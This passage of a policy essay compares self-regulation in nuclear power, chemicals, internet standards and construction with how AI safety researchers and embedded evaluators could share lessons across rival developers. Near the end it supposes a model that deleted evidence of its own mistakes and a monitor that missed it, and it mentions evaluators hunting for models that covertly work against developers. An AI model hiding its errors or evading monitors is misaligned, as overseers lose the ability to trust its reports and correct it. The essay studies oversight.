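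King and Lenox say INPO also benefited from having few companies to deal with and from government regulation that muted competition between them. The muted competition may matter less than it seems. Around 2000, utilities with regulated prices sold about half of America's reactors to companies that competed in electricity markets. The economist Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that safety did not deteriorate after the sales and improved on some measures. Competition to sell electricity evidently need not wreck such a system once it is working. However, the new owners were competing to run existing reactors well, whereas AI developers compete to build the next model first, and a safety measure that delays it shrinks their lead.

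### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The American chemical industry also acted after a disaster. In 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the reputation of every chemical company suffered. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. In October 1989, the Chemical Manufacturers Association created a safety programme called Responsible Care and required its members to take part.

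The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had ten principles and six codes, containing more than 100 management practices. Companies had to adopt these practices, but the programme set no performance targets. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could decide how much and by what method. It assessed its own progress each year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. The industry's trade association said it would expel companies that persistently ignored the programme, but at the time of King and Lenox's study it had never expelled one. A member of the association's board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was part of the reason for the lack of expulsions, because it restricts the penalties that competitors can impose on one another.

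King and Lenox tested whether members of the programme reduced their pollution faster than other firms. They used a public register in which American factories must report releases of toxic chemicals, and covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its danger, which they judged by how little of it a company may spill before it has to report an accident. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. For each year and each narrow branch of the industry, they then estimated how much a plant of a given size would emit, so that a plant would not score badly merely because it was large or in a dirty line of business.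 If E is a plant's weighted emissions and E* is the estimate, the plant's score depends on E − E*, and a positive score means that the plant is dirtier than expected. A firm's score was the average for its plants, weighted by their size, and the firm improved if its score fell from one year to the next.

Members polluted more than comparable firms when the programme began, and in the main analysis they also improved more slowly. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, but that check relies on the few firms that joined or left after 1990, so it is weak evidence about the rest. They were cautious about saying that membership slowed improvement, and more confident that it had not sped it up.

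Over the same period, the whole industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members improved at the same pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the firms outside it. Members were also supposed to train their suppliers and customers, and if this helped non-members, the comparison understates the programme's effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more accurately at the start and so looked dirtier by comparison.

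A firm could join a self-regulation scheme, gain respectability and change very little. King and Lenox call this a smoke screen, because shared membership makes careless firms harder to tell from careful ones. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, adds that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, which tempts each firm to leave the effort to others.

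The association held thousands of meetings and other forums a year, where members could discuss problems and compare methods. An earlier study of sixteen plants, which King and Lenox cite, found that the programme had the most influence on firms that already had some environmental programme. The specialists at those firms may well have learned a great deal from each other, but King and Lenox found no sign that this made members as a group improve faster than firms outside the programme.

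In 2002, an industry representative told a student newspaper asking about the research that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes, and that a new security programme required outside verification (Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002)). From 2005, every member also had to be certified by an outside auditor. King had argued that successful programmes often use outsiders to check compliance, so the change was a good test of that idea.

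*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with others in a sample of 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, and found that certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions, on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison for accidents, using 1,136 plants owned by 566 firms over the same years, and found no significant effect on how likely or how severe accidents were. Certification may have had a benefit too small for these studies to detect, but they should have detected a large one.

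The auditors probably made little difference because they certified a company's management system and not its emissions, so a company could follow every required procedure and still pollute as much as before. Certification also made breaches easier to detect but didn't make the sanction much heavier, and in the simple model of gain, detection and sanction, a norm depends on both. King says in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes also use pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline members.

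Responsible Care resembles the AI companies' safety frameworks, in which each developer sets many of its own thresholds and describes the procedures it will follow. The chemical industry had about 1,500 firms, whereas only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, so a careless one is easier to notice. But toxic releases can be weighed, and the law required factories both inside and outside the programme to report them. No equivalent register exists for AI, and Davies and Bearman found that even the monitorability figures developers publish are hard to compare.

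### Internet engineers who hum

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the technical standards that let computers exchange data, including the one that encrypts most web traffic. It has no formal members, and anyone can join a working group's mailing list. Participants speak as individuals, though many work for competing companies. The IETF is too large to be one community of practice, but a working group whose regulars have argued for years about the same protocol fits the definition well.

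The norms cover how engineers make decisions as well as what they build. Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, explains that the organisation is not supposed to run on majority rule. At a meeting, the chair may ask those in favour of a proposal to hum and then those against, which shows roughly how people feel without producing a count. The chair then asks the objectors for their reasons. The group has to consider and answer each objection but does not have to give way, and the chair can declare "rough consensus" while somebody is still objecting, according to the guide *How the IETF works*. A majority of 51 per cent is not enough for rough consensus.

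Resnick argues in two headings that a proposal with one hundred people for it and five against might not have rough consensus, while one with five for and one hundred against might. There is no consensus if the five objectors have found a security hole that nobody can explain away, but there can be if the hundred objectors are only repeating a complaint the group has already answered. So a company can't be sure of getting its way by sending more employees. Resnick wrote the document because working groups were drifting away from this ideal. They increasingly behaved as if they were voting, and people came away from some of them convinced that consensus had produced bad compromises.

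Patents give employers a more direct way to profit from a standard. An engineer could persuade a group to adopt a method without mentioning that their employer has patented it, and everyone who used the standard might later have to pay. The IETF therefore requires participants to disclose any relevant patent they personally know about that they or their employer control. They don't have to search the company's files. If an employer forbids an engineer to disclose a patent, the engineer has to stay out of that discussion. Once a patent is disclosed, the group can still adopt the method, and it can ask the company for its licensing terms.

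Peers can enforce this rule to some extent. The people who run a working group can warn an engineer who breaks it, stop that person from editing documents or, in a serious case, bar them from the mailing list. Courts can go further. In 2008 a US appeals court upheld a ruling that Qualcomm could not enforce two video patents against products that used a particular standard, because the company had concealed the patents from the organisation that wrote it. That case involved a different standards body, but it shows that an employer can lose patent income when a professional rule is broken.

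Employers still have a lot of influence, since they pay salaries and travel costs and decide which problems their engineers have time for. The first page of Resnick's guide names his employer, Qualcomm. Rival firms' engineers could still agree on IETF standards, but the process slowed between 1993 and 2003. The economist Timothy Simcoe linked the slowdown to conflicts over who would profit as the internet became commercial.

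Engineers designing an encryption standard kept a security norm that some companies opposed, but they could not stop companies from taking their request to another standards body. In 2016, representatives of American banks asked the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) working group designing the new standard, TLS 1.3, to keep an older method of exchanging keys, which the banks used to decrypt and inspect traffic inside their own networks. The engineers had decided to remove the method because it let anyone who later stole a server's long-term key read old recorded messages. They refused to put it back, and the IETF published the standard without it in 2018. Later that year, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute published a variant that gave companies a way to inspect traffic.

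No study appears to have measured how often IETF norms override what employers want, so these cases show only that it happens. They also depend on a commercial incentive that AI safety norms lack. A browser that ignores the common standard can't connect to most websites, so its maker usually has a reason to comply, whereas an AI model with unreadable reasoning still works well for its customers. IETF engineers also develop their standards on public mailing lists, while safety researchers at AI developers must often avoid describing the system they are worried about.

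### Safety on an Italian building site

The sociologists Silvia Gherardi and Davide Nicolini applied the idea of communities of practice to safety. Their 2000 article, *To transfer is to transform*, treats safety on a building site as expertise that is part of everyday work and that people keep redefining and renegotiating. On this view, a safety rule that works on one site changes when people adopt it on another.

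A later study, Gherardi and Nicolini's *Learning In A Constellation of Interconnected Practices* (2002), compared how engineers, site foremen and main contractors in one medium-sized building cooperative in Modena explained accidents. According to Hislop's *Taking Account of Structure* (2006), the engineers took a technical view of safety, the foremen thought about relationships between people, and the contractors thought about safety within a budget.

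After a worker falls from a scaffold, an engineer might ask whether the scaffold had a proper guardrail, a foreman whether the crew knew one another well enough to notice that somebody was in trouble, and a contractor what it would cost to prevent another fall and still finish on time. All of them want fewer accidents. Gherardi and Nicolini describe how people on a building site discussed safety and reached agreements that were provisional and unstable, with much disagreement remaining.

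The research contains little about punishment because it does not trace who broke a particular norm and what happened to them as a result. Hislop thinks it gives too little attention to the positions from which people speak, and other critics have said much the same of Wenger. The engineers admitted they had learned about safety on site, not at university, but their degrees still gave their views more authority than the foremen's. A contractor who spent too much on safety risked losing the job or even the business. Hislop does not think such pressures determine what anyone does, but acting against them has negative consequences.

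Something similar can happen inside an AI developer. A safety researcher may see a fall in monitorability as the loss of a safeguard, while an executive sees it as a risk to weigh against lower computing costs. Both could agree that monitorability matters and still disagree about whether to release the model. Safety researchers at rival companies may therefore understand one another better than they understand their own executives, which makes it easier for them to learn together but does not help them persuade anyone at their own companies.

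The comparison is limited. Everyone in the study worked on the same firm's projects, so it didn't test whether foremen at rival firms agreed. Builders also know what a fall looks like and can usually find the cause, whereas AI researchers are trying to prevent some kinds of accident that have never happened, and they disagree about whether those are likely.

### How the four cases compare with AI

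| Case | Shared fate after an accident | Can others see a breach? | Outside enforcer | Gain from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear operators | Strong: the government could close every plant, and operators share the cost of a large accident | Peer inspectors can; the public mostly can't | The NRC and the insurer | The cost of a repair or a shutdown |
| Responsible Care | Moderate: the whole industry's reputation suffers | Emissions are public, but effort is hard to see | None within the programme at first; auditors from 2005 | The cost of cleaner production |
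| Internet engineers | Strong for flaws in a common protocol | Usually, because products have to work together; hidden patents are harder to find | Courts, in some patent disputes | Often small, but large for a hidden patent |
| Builders in Modena | Strong on the site, though workers face more of the danger than contractors | People on the site often can | Employers and public inspectors | Time and money |
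| AI developers | Uncertain: an accident could bring restrictions on everyone or customers for a rival | Mostly only if the developer discloses it or lets evaluators in | Evaluators can report, and the EU can fine; no American agency appears to license models | Possibly a lead of several months |

AI developers behave in some ways as if they shared a fate. Anthropic's chief executive treated the Hugging Face attack as a reason for every company, including his own, to slow down. But Anthropic does not have to help pay for the damage when OpenAI has an accident, whereas a nuclear operator would have to for another operator. Its interest in how OpenAI runs its tests depends on how it expects governments and customers to react to an accident, and it may have to guess.

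The largest difference between AI and these industries is how much a firm can gain by abandoning a shared standard. A utility that postpones maintenance saves some money, and a chemical company that keeps an old process avoids the cost of a new one, but neither gets a chance to overtake the rest of its industry. An AI developer that drops an expensive safeguard might get that chance, and it may also fear that a rival will drop the safeguard first. Peer inspection strong enough to keep reactors well run could therefore still be too weak for AI.

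Secrecy may be less of an obstacle than it seems, since INPO also keeps its detailed findings from the public. METR and the other evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI already resemble INPO's visiting teams in some respects, and they can publish some of what they find. But a bad INPO rating can raise a company's insurance costs, and the regulator can close the plant if it finds the same faults. METR can report publicly that a developer's safeguards are poor, but it can't make the developer pay more for insurance or stop training its next model.

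## Which of Wenger's cultivation principles can work here, and who could apply them?

Nuclear operators could bring their specialists together through an institute with its own staff and budget. Safety researchers at rival AI developers have no equivalent, though somebody could still help them meet and learn from one another. Wenger's 2002 handbook with Richard McDermott and William Snyder gives seven principles for doing this, and Corrigan (2014), in *Cultivating Communities of Practice*, lists them:

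1. Design for evolution. Start small and let the community change as members find out what they need.
2. Open a dialogue between inside and outside perspectives. Members know the subject best, but an outsider may notice what they have missed.
3. Invite different levels of participation. A few people organise, others attend regularly, and many mostly listen.
4. Develop both public and private community spaces. Hold events for all members, and help individuals talk to each other in between.
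5. Focus on value. Do things that are worth the time of the members and of whoever pays them.
6. Combine familiarity and excitement. Keep a comfortable routine, and interrupt it now and then with something new.
7. Create a rhythm for the community. Meet often enough to keep going but not so often that people tire of it.

Wenger and his two co-authors warn that their principles "are not recipes" (quoted in Steins, 2002, *Seven Principles For Cultivating Communities Of Practice*), so an organiser may adapt one that doesn't fit.

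In most of *Cultivating Communities of Practice*, Wenger, McDermott and Snyder assume that an organisation supports a community because it benefits from it. They present these communities as a way to build "lasting competitive advantage", with examples from DaimlerChrysler, McKinsey and Shell. The company pays for a coordinator and for members' time, and gets better engineers in return. If the members work for rival companies, a company that pays for this also improves its competitors' engineers.

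The last chapter of *Cultivating Communities of Practice* extends the approach beyond single organisations, and according to one review, the book gives advice for communities in one organisation or several. But working across organisations is easier when they don't compete, and the government auditors from Eastern Europe and Central Asia were not competitors.

### Principles that need little change

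Designing for evolution suits rivals because none of them has to promise much at first. Researchers might begin by comparing published tests and move on to incidents once they see that nobody abuses the discussion. Company lawyers could slow this down considerably if they approve every new topic separately, so it helps if the first permission covers a range of subjects.

Different levels of participation are also possible. A researcher whose employer forbids them to speak can still listen, and one who isn't allowed to attend can read whatever the group publishes. The organisers should include some people from outside the developers, since a developer can withdraw its staff at any time. Wenger-Trayner and Wenger-Trayner say the idea that a true community has no leaders is mostly false, because somebody has to make decisions and put the right conditions in place.

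Combining familiarity and excitement takes little effort. An occasional guest from aviation safety or AI ethics would also help with the field's insularity, which the handbook's chapter on downsides describes well. According to getAbstract's *Building Communities of Practice*, members may value their own subject too highly, or enjoy each other's company so much that they stop working on it. They may also become so absorbed in current problems that they forget what the community has already learned.

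A regular rhythm of meetings matters more among rivals than inside one company. In von Hippel's model, people trade know-how only if they are likely enough to deal with each other again, and fixing meeting dates a year ahead makes this more likely. But AI developers nearly always have a product launch coming up, and they may cancel meetings because of it.

### Value to whom?

A community inside one company can justify itself by saving the company money. The Wenger-Trayners give the example of a member who sends a colleague last year's client proposal, so the colleague only has to adjust it. If the colleague works for a competitor, the sender's company has helped a rival win business.

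An organiser should start with tests for dangerous behaviour, which benefit researchers, employers and the public. Their interests diverge when the researchers conclude that a profitable model is not ready for release. The public may then gain a great deal from the researchers' judgement while the employer loses, and a community that won employers' support by promising to save them money will find this hard to discuss. The community should tell employers at the start that it also exists to protect the public, even if one or two then stay away.

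Companies may find it worthwhile to share lessons in a group even when an exchange between two of them would not be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each company brings one lesson to a meeting. Each lesson gives every other company a benefit of 3, while the work and embarrassment of sharing it are a loss of 5 to its owner. With two companies, each gains 3 and loses 5, for a net loss of 2. With four, each gains 9 and loses 5, for a net gain of 4. A company benefits overall when 3(*n* − 1) is more than 5, where *n* is the number of companies that contribute, so three are enough. The loss from sharing would probably rise somewhat with each extra rival in the room.

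The arrangement is fragile, though, because a company that listens without contributing receives 9 and gives up nothing. If two of the four do this, the other two each give up 5 to receive 3, and will soon stop contributing too. Attendance therefore has to depend on contributing.

Employers will also want to know what they gain from the community. The Wenger-Trayners think an organiser can make a good case for its value by tracing how members changed their practice. For instance, an organiser could ask each company after six months whether it now checks samples of what its training systems receive, as Redwood Research recommended, and whether those checks have caught any problems.

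### Private conversations

The handbook's "public" spaces are events open to all members, though they may be closed to everyone else. The private spaces are the calls and lunches between those events. Members who have helped each other in private are more willing to admit a failure in front of the group, so the two kinds of space depend on each other.

Competition strains the private spaces most. The handbook's chapter on the principles, *Seven Principles for Cultivating Communities of Practice*, opens with circuit designers in Silicon Valley who examine one member's diagrams, look for faults and argue about which of two designs is better. If those designers worked for rival companies, the diagrams would be trade secrets. AI safety researchers have the same difficulty whenever the safety problem lies in the design. A researcher who wants advice on why a model has become harder to monitor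 may have to explain how the model works.

Since OpenAI's leak investigation, researchers also have reason to fear that a private call will look suspicious. A company that forbade all such contact would lose what its staff learn from outsiders. A better arrangement would resemble the one at the steel minimills, where managers usually knew and approved of their engineers trading know-how. A researcher could tell a manager which outsiders they talk to and about which subjects, without reporting what anyone said. The dismissed researchers asked OpenAI for clear rules of roughly this kind. Under such rules, people could talk privately about methods, published results, the quality of somebody's work and whether an odd result is worth pursuing. They still couldn't discuss an unreleased design, including the question at the centre of the Astra dispute, so the principle can be applied only in part.

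### Evaluators who work inside the developers

The handbook recommends that insiders lead, with an outsider to broaden their perspective. Developers' safety researchers have had plenty of outsiders to talk to, but those outsiders often lacked the facts. In the autumn of 2026, two developers began giving some outsiders inside access.

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some was commercially sensitive, so it wanted evaluators to see the evidence and share reasoned conclusions. It was also working with SecureBio and Accenture and had begun talks with Hugging Face. Six METR employees received company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives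 Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, stressed that the company could not veto what they published.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements for four organisations, described in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Besides METR and Apollo Research, it chose Transluce, a non-profit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire, a company that studies their internal workings.

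| Evaluator and host | Work | Publication | What the developer can hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people assess risks, with employee-like access | METR publishes its assessments, and Anthropic has no veto | Anthropic can require redactions of some sensitive information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people spend four months looking for models that covertly work against their developer | Apollo publishes two reports | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
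| METR at OpenAI | METR looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and sets its own priorities within it | METR publishes independently | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests | Transluce has editorial control | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
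| Goodfire at OpenAI | Researchers analyse models' internal workings to monitor and debug training | Goodfire publishes some findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | OpenAI can redact confidential information |

OpenAI can also ask its evaluators to delay publication. At both companies, an evaluator can publish an unwelcome conclusion, but the developer can remove some of the reasons for it. The evaluators have tried to limit the damage by insisting on their right to describe what is missing. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the agreement. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* promises to report which access requests OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected the conclusions. Transluce will also give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee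 of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes there.

The ban on results about internal-only models is harder to work around. A model can do harm before release if the company lets it act as an agent during testing, and the public would learn nothing about it from Transluce.

Another of OpenAI's terms bars Apollo from publishing what it learns from talking to OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitor often misses one kind of behaviour. Apollo can use the remark to decide where to look, and can publish the fault if its own test finds it. If it can't run such a test and OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can only say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. The term helps learning because the engineer can speak with less fear that the remark will be published,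 but it also leaves the company in control of facts that only its staff know.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought the agreements fell short of Sam Altman's September pledge of employee-level access. Transluce agrees that its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz also thought Goodfire's part looked like contract work, and cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but the company had turned it down.

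### Can evaluators carry norms between rivals?

Few others have had inside access to as many competing developers as METR. It has tested rival companies' models since March 2023, when it evaluated GPT-4 and Claude, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. In its pilot assessment of early 2026, METR asked Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for the same kinds of access, including their most capable internal models and raw chains of thought.

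An evaluator in this position can pass on a standard without revealing a developer's secrets. If the evaluator finds that one developer regularly checks whether its training system has accidentally scored the chain of thought, it can ask the next developer how they make the same check. The second developer then learns that careful companies do this, without learning anything about the first developer's models. If the evaluator publishes the question, developers it has never visited can learn the same thing.

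Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a more formal version, in which a developer makes specific safety claims and evaluators try to verify or disprove them. This closely resembles how community members test claims to competence in Wenger's theory. The evaluators have also begun to set their own norms. Transluce will describe its working conditions at OpenAI using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. The governance institute GovAI wants developers to host evaluators continuously. Its *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear ways to escalate concerns.

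Judgement is harder to teach than procedure. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that people can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgement. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks talk of "auditing" is premature because there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. While an accountant can check a company's books against established rules, a METR researcher often has to decide what ambiguous evidence means, and others can learn to do this well only if they can see the evidence. METR could not show most of its best evidence about Anthropic's research, so readers learned its conclusion but could not practise reaching one themselves.

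The other doubt concerns evaluators' dependence on the companies. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant would normally have to withdraw from auditing people they had lived with or dated.

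As a precaution, METR relies on donations and accepts none from AI companies or from frontier companies' employees, though it acknowledges using a significant amount of free access to their models. This access has not stopped METR from contradicting Anthropic, its host. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. But Anthropic has not yet had to choose between hosting METR and doing something it badly wants to do, and an evaluator that expects to lose access might soften its criticism without anyone noticing.

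I think Gyges is right about enforcement but wrong about learning. Researchers tell METR things they would hide from an inspector because of friendships that would disqualify an auditor. An organisation that tried to be both a trusted colleague and a strict inspector would probably do one job badly. OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods, which normally make people wait before moving between an evaluator and a company it assesses. These periods protect independence, but very long ones would slow down the people whose moves connect the network.

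The remaining problem is protecting developers' secrets. OpenAI suspected its three researchers of passing details of its designs to Ryan Greenblatt, whom METR's website now lists as a member of its technical staff. OpenAI may well want a say in which METR employees it admits, as it has with Transluce. An evaluator that knows several rivals' secrets is also an attractive target for theft. METR (2026) reported that in March attackers stole a key for using public models, and that in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point left open by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, and it increased its spending on security.

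### Who could bring the researchers together?

A convener needs money, the companies' cooperation and enough independence to carry on when one of them is annoyed.

| Convener | Who pays | Who can close it | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry body | Member companies | Member companies | Its members have already agreed how to share some information | Employers control the agenda |
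| Non-profit | Donors | Its board, or donors who stop giving | It can invite evaluators and people who have left a developer | Developers can keep their staff away |
| Government institute | Taxpayers | Ministers or legislators | It can handle state secrets and give companies a reason to attend | People may fear that a confession will reach a regulator |
| Professional association | Members | Members | No employer can close it | Researchers would have to build it first |

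The Frontier Model Forum could organise meetings fastest, because the developers belong to it and it has a legal agreement for exchanging information. But people would be reluctant to discuss an employer's recklessness in a body their employers fund.

Government institutes are less stable than they look. Britain and the United States both dropped the word "safety" from the names of their institutes in 2025. The American one was about to get a new director in April 2026, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. Researchers who have confided in one government may not trust the next, even if the institute survives such changes.

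A professional association would be the hardest for employers to control. AI safety doesn't appear to have one that can discipline or exclude members. If each of the roughly 1,100 people in the 2025 estimate paid $200 a year, an association would have $220,000 annually, enough for perhaps two staff and some meetings. It could start without licensing power and might earn some authority later.

Until then, a small non-profit seems the best choice, with several donors so that no single donor can close it. It should not also be an evaluator, because researchers would speak less freely in front of an organisation that was about to publish a report on their employer. American aviation solved a similar problem in 1976. Pilots send confidential reports of their mistakes to NASA rather than to the Federal Aviation Administration, which pays for the system, because the Administration can suspend a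 pilot's licence and NASA can't. NASA removes identifying details before it publishes the lessons.

### A closed meeting on safety incidents

Suppose such a non-profit holds a one-day meeting every quarter for about twenty people. Each developer sends two researchers, and the rest come from evaluators and universities. A month before one meeting, a researcher at one developer writes a page about a model that deleted evidence of its own mistakes. The page explains what the model did, who noticed, what the monitor missed and what the team changed, but leaves out the model's design and release date.

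The researcher's employer has ten days to remove trade secrets, but may not remove a fact just because it is embarrassing. The convener then takes out the company's name and sends the page to the other participants. At the meeting, somebody from another company may recognise the behaviour and explain how their team caught it sooner. The convener publishes the lesson within two months, after everyone has checked that it reveals nothing it shouldn't.

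| Obstacle | Rule |
|---|---|
| An employer may treat the conversation as a leak | Each employer signs a standing consent that lists the permitted subjects, and promises not to punish anyone for staying within it |
| An account may expose a trade secret | The employer checks the written account first, and speakers add no design details |
| The company fears embarrassment | The convener removes names, and evaluators and universities also bring accounts |
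| Some companies may only listen | A developer that brings nothing to two meetings in a row loses its seats until it contributes |
| The meeting may break competition law | A competition lawyer attends, and nobody discusses prices, release dates or plans to slow down |
| Nobody can prove later what people shared | The convener keeps the written accounts and a list of who attended, but makes no recordings |
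| An evaluator may publish what it hears | Evaluators may use it only if they establish it independently |
| A company dismisses a participant | The person may still attend the sessions that discuss published lessons |
| The public learns nothing | The convener publishes each lesson, and no company may delay a report that the law requires |

Removing names gives only modest protection in a small group. If the accounts come from four developers, a listener from one of them can rule out their own company and has a one in three chance of guessing the source correctly. With ten organisations, the chance falls to one in nine. Even four developers may be enough to make sharing worthwhile. In the earlier example of an embarrassing incident, each company gained 10 by keeping quiet and 20 − 12 = 8 by sharing, because it lost 12 through exposure. If the chance of exposure is one in three, the expected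 loss is 4, and each company gains 16 by sharing. But an unusual incident may reveal which company it came from whatever details the convener removes, and the company would then gain only 8 by sharing, less than the 10 from keeping quiet.

Written accounts of the meetings could clear a researcher whose employer suspects them of leaking something at a meeting where it never came up. But a plaintiff may be able to demand the accounts for use in court, so companies' lawyers will want them short and factual. The most useful remarks will probably come in the discussion, which nobody writes down.

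Employers are most likely to object to the standing consent, since it limits their freedom to dismiss people. A company might accept a narrower version that covers only incidents it has already fixed. If most developers still refused, two willing ones could begin with a few evaluators and universities. By the earlier numbers, two developers that exchange one lesson each are both worse off, so they would benefit from meeting only if the evaluators and universities brought accounts of their own.
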